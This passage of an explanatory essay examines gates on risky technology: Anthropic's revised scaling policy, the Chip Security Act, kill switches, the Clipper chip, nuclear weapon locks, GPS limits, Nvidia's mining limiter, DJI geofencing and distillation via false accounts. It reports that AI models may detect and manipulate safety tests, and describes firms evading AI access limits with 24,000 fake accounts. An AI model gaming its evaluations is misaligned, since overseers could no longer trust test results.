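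The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections, from the stricter standards it thinks the whole industry should meet. Anthropic promises to delay development to meet those stricter standards in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, with good evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, in which case Anthropic will match them. If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

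That gap covers the case people worry about most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also implies that the earlier gate was never as firm as it looked.

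In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, narrowly sided with the company. It thought being honest about constraints was better than making commitments that nobody would keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So a company can hold back without a rule that forces it to. But pausing general release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping development, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

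In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls for legislation that would apply to every AI company (Amodei, 2026). It would include risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still opposes halting development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A law would largely stop companies from using domestic rivals as an excuse, but they could still point to foreign ones.

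### Margins, updates and closed gates

A designer who can't specify the danger precisely can set the threshold low, so that the gate closes well before the danger is likely. Anthropic did this with ASL-3 and again with the wide safety margin on Fable 5. The great advantage of a wide margin is that nobody has to make another decision when the capability arrives. But it also blocks some honest users from the first day. If a classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless requests, and there are a million such requests a day, it turns away 365,000 a year. If the feared capability never arrives, those refusals protect nobody, and they continue until someone is confident enough to narrow the margin. They are easier to accept when the margin covers a small field, as with ASL-3, than when it covers ordinary programming. A margin also helps only if it applies to the right measure. A lower performance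 threshold in the 2022 chip rule would not have caught the A800, because Nvidia complied by reducing the chip's interconnect bandwidth instead.

An updatable rule burdens honest users much less while the danger is absent, because it can stay loose or even blank. FlexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor for AI chips, would work this way. If the capability never comes, the owner will have paid for unused hardware, and somebody will have paid staff to watch for a threat and keep the update system secure. Delay is a larger problem. The Commerce Department needed a year to revise its thresholds and longer to respond to the H20, and Nvidia sold chips legally in the meantime. The DNA update worked because researchers tested the gate before any attacker was known to have done so, and that testing has to continue for as long as design tools improve. Updates can also loosen a gate, as when Anthropic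 updated its policy in February 2026 and removed its firmest commitment.

The strictest design keeps the gate closed until the system passes its tests. OpenAI moved towards this in September when it called for safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. This approach requires showing that a particular system is safe enough, without anyone having to predict the dangerous capability. Showing this is often hard because a test can reveal that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability may just mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which would make a pass weaker evidence of safety as the stakes rise.

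A closed gate is also the most wasteful design if the fear is mistaken, because it holds back every benefit of the system along with the imagined harm. OpenAI's experience in August gives some idea of the losses. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A company with other work to do can absorb a delay of weeks. If the tests have no agreed standard for passing, the delay could last indefinitely, and pressure to approve the system anyway would grow.

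A closed gate fits best where decisions are few and a mistake would be hard to reverse, as at the start of a very large training run. It would work poorly for millions of daily requests, where a narrow margin and frequent updates do less harm to honest users.

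## Who holds the key, and who else wants it?

Whoever holds the key to a working gate has power over everyone who has to pass through it. In June 2026 Anthropic held the key to its own models, but one letter from the Commerce Department made it lock out every customer. A key holder can also refuse service for its own reasons, have the key stolen, or use the gate for purposes nobody mentioned when it was built.

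Theft can do a lot of damage because one key may give access to many systems. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at about two dozen organizations. One of the mailboxes belonged to Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the export controls on AI chips. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and not retired it. In a chip scheme, someone who stole the key that signs offline licences could keep smuggled chips running. The manufacturer's firmware key would give a thief even more control, because firmware can also stop a chip.

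An authorization gate can quickly be put to new uses. The United States requires licences for chip exports for national security reasons. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls while giving the US government a key. The administration wanted the public to have strong encryption, but it also wanted to keep its ability to wiretap criminals.

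Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two halves, each useless alone, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short packet containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the chip's serial number from the packet, request both halves, and use them to decrypt the call.

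Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the technology industry opposed the plan. The encryption method was classified, so the public had to trust the government's assurance that it was sound. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, so the gate would have bound only people who didn't try to get past it.

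Few people bought the chip. Using it was voluntary, free encryption software without a government key was already available, and foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose calls American agencies could decrypt. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996. As far as anyone knows, nobody stole the keys, but the chip had so few users that there was little reason to try.

Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, which lobbies for tighter export controls, quotes a former US official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap will widen to 17 times by 2027. A customer who dislikes a gate on an Nvidia chip may accept it because the ungated alternative is so much slower. This makes a gate on AI chips more likely to last than Clipper was, and makes its key more valuable.

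### Wiretaps required by law

In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Regulators extended the law to broadband and many internet phone services in 2005. The wiretap function spread across the country because customers could not avoid it by choosing another phone company.

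In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American phone companies and may have reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information covered by law enforcement requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. China denied involvement.

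It isn't clear that the wiretap law made the break-in easier. The intruders exploited weaknesses in ordinary network equipment, and they also took call records and other data that phone companies would hold even without the law. But the law had required each company to maintain a system especially valuable to spies. In December 2024, US officials advised Americans worried about the intrusion to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, for which no phone company or government holds a key.

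An earlier case more closely resembles a gate built before anyone needs it. In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains that the intruders used wiretapping functions that had arrived in a software upgrade. Vodafone had not bought the system for managing legal wiretaps, so it wasn't using those functions itself and had no proper way to detect others using them.

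### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give the US government a way to check whether exported AI chips are still where they should be. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, originally planned rules that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*.

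The *Chip Security Act*, which Foster and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require only the tracking. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported AI chip and a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that this study could lead to a kill switch, and that even the tracking mechanism might give attackers a new way in.

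Trade associations for the semiconductor and technology industries wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. According to Transformer, they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. A draft revision of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) from that month already accepted audits and company certifications as alternatives to tracking. Huizenga drafted an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to add the Act to that year's defence bill, but the Act did not become law.

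The committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to the think tank American Compass. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The charge made the effort more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

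By then the bill was considerably weaker. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares its deadlines with those of the May 2025 version. Huizenga revised the text again in June with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted mechanisms | Location verification | Audits, attestations, pings or others | Audits, attestations, pings or others |
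| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger ones appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Attestations here are companies' statements that all their chips are accounted for, a looser sense of the word than a signed report from the chip itself. In the June text, they can come from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce would choose which mechanism to require and could vary it by region and company. It might let a large American cloud company certify its own chips but require pings from a little-known reseller. This discretion would let Commerce put the burden where smuggling is more likely,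 but also favour some companies over others.

Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits. An owner who knows when the inspector is coming has time to borrow or move chips. Commerce could fix this in its rules, but the bill doesn't require it to.

The longer deadlines matter because sales are growing fast. Stronger mechanisms could come as late as four years after enactment, instead of three under the original bill.

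Supporters had to promise that the mechanism would only monitor chips. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

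This clause removes a duty but does not prohibit anything. Another item in the same list preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers, so a later administration could try to require a kill switch under a different law. The study of stronger mechanisms no longer mentions modifying illicitly acquired chips, but it still covers any other method of preventing unauthorized use that Commerce considers appropriate.

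Commerce would also have wide discretion to require less. In March the requirement applied "to the maximum extent practicable", but by June it applied only as far as it was consistent with the department's own recommendations, due 210 days after enactment. Commerce could also waive any requirement after consulting three other departments, if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security, and that its existing export control powers had not been enough to deal with problems caused by large volumes of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before the waiver.

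The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government's side of the scheme would need ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people could process records and licence applications but could not visit many data centres.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group that doubted tracking was feasible, also objected in March 2026 that the mandates were "new" and "untested". Supporters reply that Nvidia itself called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the industry's demand for validation at global scale as a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without first deploying it.

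Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia, published by MIT Technology Review in November, supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled that the company's representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

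Foster has a stake in the bill, and being able to build a tracker doesn't mean it will withstand smugglers. Even so, the industry's better argument is the loss of trust. If foreign governments see American chips as surveillance devices, some customers may prefer Huawei's even when they are slower, and tracking would then cover fewer of the world's chips.

### The bill's fate in Congress

Huizenga offered the June text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July the Senate's package of changes to its own defence bill was due to include the Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that Democrats had just voted against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and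 the bill's cost. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July with less Democratic support than usual, as Bullis (2026) reported in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and the final text was expected within days. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline, exporters may not need a security mechanism until December 2027.

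### Nvidia and China on kill switches

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let sales of it resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

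Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. In an August blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they never should. He said a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control that criminals or hostile states could learn to use, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished kill switches from software that the owner chooses to use, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

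That is a good argument against a switch built into the circuit, but a less convincing one against anyone holding such a key, because Nvidia already holds one that could do much the same. Its chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Petrie's licensing design would need little more than a firmware update. Owners can refuse to install an update, which is an important protection, but governments could remove it by making updates compulsory.

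Location verification by ping doesn't need a kill switch, but a foreign buyer has little way to confirm that signed firmware contains only the location check, or that the next version will. China's government also had a commercial reason to raise doubts about the H20, since it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But the doubts had some basis, because Foster's original plan would have kept unlicensed chips from starting. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a system to verify the licence before a chip could connect.

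Beijing has since objected to the American measures as a whole. After the July reports about the defence bill, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### When a government approves the customers

The US government also sought a role in access to models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for review now had to consider that the same government could restrict a released model without warning. That would make it harder to decline, even if no official threatened the developer.

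Only customers approved by the US government could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same was true of Mythos 5 when it returned in late June. Approving customers gives a government more discretion than reviewing a model. In a review, officials can run the same tests on every developer's model and publish the standard for passing. To approve customers, they have to judge each company, and may be tempted to consider whether it is a political ally, a critic or a competitor of one.

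There are still reasons to have government officials approve applicants. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign military, which an AI company could not find out from a business registration and a photo ID. A company also has a commercial interest in approving large customers. The government could use its information without having full control over access if the developer approved applicants under published criteria and officials could object to individual names, with reasons. Officials would then have to justify each refusal, whereas if they drew up the list themselves, they could leave a company out without anyone deciding to refuse it.

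### Splitting the key

Requiring two separately held keys, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, would protect against one dishonest or careless official. Modern cryptography allows more flexible arrangements, in which any k of n holders can act together but fewer than k learn nothing about the key.

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. To let any three of five people recover a secret number s, choose random numbers a and b and draw the curve

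f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Each person receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, including its value at x = 0, which is s. With only two points, every value of s remains possible. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. Related methods let the holders produce a joint signature without assembling the key in one place, where someone could steal it.

Choosing k and n means balancing the risk of theft against the risk of deadlock. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupted and, separately, a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed.

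| Who must agree | Chance that corrupted holders can use the key | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five holders does better than relying on a single holder on both measures, but only if the holders fail independently. The two halves of each Clipper key were held in different departments, but both departments answered to the president. Five agencies of one government would have the same weakness, and so would five companies that a single court could compel. If a key affects other countries' chips, some of its holders would have to be outside the United States, which the US government may not accept.

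Since 2010, ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, has shared control of the key that secures the top level of the domain name system with volunteers from different countries. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must attend before the key can be used there. ICANN streams these key ceremonies online so that anyone can watch. In February 2020 it had to postpone one because a safe would not open. The delay did no harm, because each ceremony produces signatures for months ahead.

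An AI gate would be harder to run this way because its key holders would disagree about policy as well as procedure. Requiring chips to have licences that expire makes an off-switch reliable, but it also lets key holders shut chips down by refusing to renew. If any three of five holders can issue a licence, three who refuse can stop every chip, and if all five must agree, a single holder can. It would be safer to require broad agreement for new restrictions and let fewer holders renew licences under existing rules, although this makes it easier for a corrupt minority to keep a banned user's chips running.

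### Published rules, appeals and expiry dates

Splitting the key among several holders doesn't help if they all follow a bad rule. Publishing the rule lets users know what they must do to keep access and outsiders check whether similar applicants get similar answers. Some details have to stay secret, such as the signs that reveal a front company, but the grounds for refusal, the deadline for a decision and the number of refusals can usually be public. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no factual basis for its restrictions.

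Appeals are a weak point in American export controls. Huizenga's June text would apply the existing export law's administrative provisions to the Chip Security Act. Those provisions keep much licensing information confidential and exempt most decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A company could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it would struggle to win by showing that the decision was unreasonable.

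Even a fair appeal may come too late. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, and many lawsuits take years. To be useful, an appeal would need to be decided within days by someone other than the official who closed the gate. Whether access is allowed during the appeal should depend on the danger. A company fighting to keep a coding assistant can reasonably go on using it until the decision, but an applicant suspected of planning attacks on a power grid should not have access.

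An expiry date forces the key holder to make its case again. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling the most advanced chips to China would last 18 months, whereas the June text of the Chip Security Act sets no end date for its requirements. But an expiry date can offer little protection when the public doesn't know how a power is being used. Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2001 to help the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations, and from 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of most Americans. Congress renewed the section several times before Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection to the public in 2013. Congress ended that collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020.

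If a gate is built before the danger arrives and its rule has an expiry date, lawmakers may let the rule lapse after a few quiet years, shortly before they need it. They could let the rule expire but keep the enforcement point, so that a new law could restore the gate quickly. The Greek wiretaps are a reason for caution about that. Someone has to keep monitoring and securing a function left in the firmware, even while no rule uses it. If nobody will pay for that, removing the function is safer, even though rebuilding it would take time.

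## Which earlier gates held, and which gave way?

Most gates on AI are too new for anyone to know how long they will last, but some gates on other technologies have decades of records. The table compares four of these older gates with AI companies' limits on who may have an account, where, and how much they may use it.

| | Locks on US nuclear weapons | GPS speed and altitude cut-offs | Nvidia's mining limiter | DJI's no-fly limits | Limits on AI accounts |
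|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What lay behind the gate | A usable nuclear weapon | Navigation at missile speeds and heights | Full speed when mining Ethereum | Flight near airports, prisons and similar sites | Answers for training a rival model |
| Who held the device | US forces, some at allied bases | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer | The developer or its cloud partners |
| Who held the key | The US government | The manufacturer, under export law | Nvidia | DJI | The developer |
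| What the key holder gained by opening it | Faster use in a war | Sales to rocket builders, at the risk of prosecution | More sales to miners | Fewer complaints and no requests to review | Revenue from more accounts |
| How long it held | Since the 1960s, with no publicly known failure | More than 30 years in ordinary receivers | Weeks for the first version, a year for the next | About 11 years in the US, though some users got past it by 2017 | Companies have been getting past it since at least late 2024 |
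| How it ended | Still in use | Still in use | A mining software company broke it | DJI switched it off | Still in use |

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, meant to make the weapon useless to anyone without the code. The United States developed PALs largely because it kept weapons at its allies' bases. Around 1960 an American inspection team in West Germany and Turkey found nuclear-armed aircraft waiting on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot if he took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

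On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy decided to put locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No 160*, 1962). The US military resisted the locks for a long time. It accepted them partly because they let it scatter its weapons in a crisis, which made the weapons harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use.

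Installing the locks took much longer than deciding on them. In 1974, when two NATO members (apparently Greece and Turkey) fought, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PAL. The military took another two years to install the rest.

The locks also improved. The earliest was a three-digit combination lock with only 1,000 combinations, which would have delayed a thief more than stopped one. Later PALs take codes of up to 12 digits. After too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory.

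No one is publicly known to have defeated a PAL. Guards and fences may deserve much of the credit, since there is also no publicly known case of anyone stealing an American nuclear weapon and trying to defeat its PAL.

### The story of the eight zeros

The famous story that the code for America's nuclear missiles was 00000000 for years comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. It is about a different lock from the PAL. Crews in underground launch centres control the Minuteman missiles, which stand in silos in the United States. Before a crew could fire, it had to unlock the missiles from a panel with eight numbered wheels. Blair claimed that until 1977 the wheels had to be set to zero to unlock the missiles, and that every crew knew it.

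The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had ever been 00000000. The military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 technical manual for crews, the wheels would normally be set to zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The 1978 checklist included such a step. Blair also quotes the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes a plan to remove the unlock code from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only as part of a launch order.

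The official history is the best evidence on whether the lock could have stopped a crew from launching without orders. If the code was in the launch centre, it could not have, whatever the digits were. The denial may be narrowly true if the Air Force regarded a row of zeros as the absence of a code. There were other safeguards, including a rule that two people always had to be present.

The lock became binding in 1977 because it helped to solve a staffing problem. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. This meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. According to Blair, crews had been doing this against the rules all along. With one person asleep, the two-person rule no longer offered the same protection, so the command needed a lock that worked. For the previous 15 years, it had apparently cared more about being able to launch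 quickly.

Keeping this gate binding takes regular work. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes for the Minuteman III, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews must visit the launch sites to change the codes, which can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards.

### A speed limit in GPS receivers

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the timing of radio signals that anyone can receive, so a receiver good enough for a ship or an airliner could also help guide a ballistic missile. To prevent this, manufacturers program ordinary receivers to stop reporting a position at very high speeds or altitudes. The traditional thresholds are 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h) and 60,000 feet (about 18 km). People still call them the CoCom limits, after the committee through which Western countries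 coordinated their export controls during the Cold War, although it dissolved in 1994.

Export law keeps the gate closed. A manufacturer can sell a receiver without the limits, for example to a satellite company, but the sale may need a government licence, and an illegal sale could lead to prison. Current international guidelines on missile technology use a speed threshold of 600 metres a second, or 2,160 km/h, for receivers made for aircraft. Many products still have the older limits because nobody has a strong reason to change them.

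The gate rarely affects legitimate users, since an airliner flies at about 900 km/h and an altitude of 12 km, below both limits. The main exception is people who launch research balloons, which drift slowly but can rise above 30 km. The traditional American rule applied to receivers that worked beyond both the speed and altitude limits at once. But some manufacturers programmed theirs to shut down at either limit, so the receivers failed on balloons that were clearly not missiles, and balloonists had to learn which models to buy.

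The gate does not stop a capable state. Russia and China run their own satellite systems and build their own receivers, and hobbyists have built receivers with no limits. But the gate has kept the cheapest and most widely available parts out of fast missiles, which probably slows a weak missile programme more than a strong one.

Much of the danger now comes from weapons slower than the threshold. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136 attack drone, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers, cruises at about 185 km/h, a tenth of the old speed limit. A receiver cannot use speed to distinguish it from a light aircraft. The cut-off still works as its designers intended against ballistic missiles, but it does not stop drones this slow.

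### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers could hardly find a new graphics card, because people were buying them by the pallet to mine Ethereum. Miners had their computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle in return for newly created currency. A single high-end RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021).

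Nvidia responded by building a gate into the software for its new RTX 3060. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the software would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. At the same time, Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners. These had no video outputs, so miners could not later sell them to gamers in competition with Nvidia's new cards. The limiter therefore served Nvidia's interests as well as its gaming customers'.

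The first version lasted only weeks because Nvidia itself released a driver (the software through which a computer runs the card) without the limit, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. In May 2021 Nvidia introduced a stronger version across most of its range. By August the mining software company NiceHash could get 70% of full speed from the limited cards. NiceHash announced on 7 May 2022 that it had reached 100% on most of them (the date is from The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022).

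Two models released in early 2022 had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash got them to 90% of their full mining speed before the end of May, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The third version lost most of its effect in under five months, while the second took a year to fail completely.

Miners had a strong reason to want the limit removed. If a limited card would have earned $6 a day at full speed, halving that cost its owner about $1,100 a year, or $1.1 million for 1,000 cards. Only one company had to succeed, because it could then share its program with every miner. NiceHash could do this, and it earned fees from miners. The demand also attracted fraud. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* mentions an earlier program that promised to remove the limit but was malware.

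The limiter also had to detect one kind of computation without restricting any other, which is harder than switching a chip on or off. An offline licence like the one Petrie proposes for AI chips doesn't have to distinguish between computations. That removes one weakness, but the owner still has the chip.

Still, the limiter partly worked. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about 19 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, and for most of that time miners lost at least part of the speed they had paid for. It's hard to say whether this got more cards to gamers, because miners might have responded to slower cards by buying more of them.

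### DJI's no-fly limits

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had clear rules for drones. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas and would not fly into them (Fortune, 2015). By 2017 some users had found ways around these limits, but the limits worked for most pilots.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced the limits in the United States with warnings. Its map now showed official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and pilots could fly despite a warning. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier (DJI, 2025). It extended the change to the rest of the world from 17 November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

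The complaints that led to this were reasonable. A pilot could get the FAA's permission to fly near an airport almost instantly through an automated system, but then had to apply to DJI and wait hours or days for a person to unlock the drone. The people waiting included police and rescue teams. DJI's map also followed an international standard for the areas around airports that did not always match the FAA's boundaries, so it blocked some legal flights.

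These are good reasons to repair the gate, but they don't explain why DJI removed it. The company could have kept the block, used the FAA's map and accepted the FAA's approvals automatically. DJI also justifies the removal on the grounds that regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and that in more than a decade none of them had chosen to require geofencing. They relied on measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifying signal, like a number plate. DJI also maintains that geofencing was always a tool for education and never for enforcement, which is hard to accept because it stopped drones from taking off.

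Critics accused DJI of retaliating against the US government for considering a ban on the company's drones. DJI denied it, and the earlier change in Europe supports the denial. A simpler explanation is that DJI was paying for a gate that annoyed its customers and that no law required.

It is unclear whether the change made flying more dangerous. DJI, which had an interest in the result, reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the first year. The old system didn't prevent the best-known recent accident, in which a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles four days before the American change. The pilot got 14 days in federal prison, 30 days of home detention and a fine of $156,000. Such a penalty may deter careless pilots, but it won't stop someone who expects not to be identified.

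Drone pilots can now avoid identification more easily. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and switches off Remote ID (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). The warning suggests that some hard limits still exist, and it shows that Remote ID, which regulators preferred to geofencing, can also be bypassed.

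### False accounts at AI companies

AI developers restrict access to their models by account, region and volume of use. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and its terms forbid customers to use the model's answers to build a competitor. The model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer does not have to stop users from taking a device apart, but the gate fails when the developer misidentifies a user.

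According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted the exchanges for distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

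Those totals come to about 690 exchanges per account, which a developer with a coding agent might make in a week or two. A per-account rate limit low enough to stop the campaign would therefore also have cut off ordinary customers. Banning accounts did little, because new ones replaced them. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across many accounts, and it caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

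Other American organizations have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), dates the activity to at least late 2024 and covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It alleges that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three months before the advisory, and the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks of that time.

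Chinese officials rejected the advisory the next day. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had not read the reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The three companies Anthropic named had not responded when TechInformed covered the story in February.

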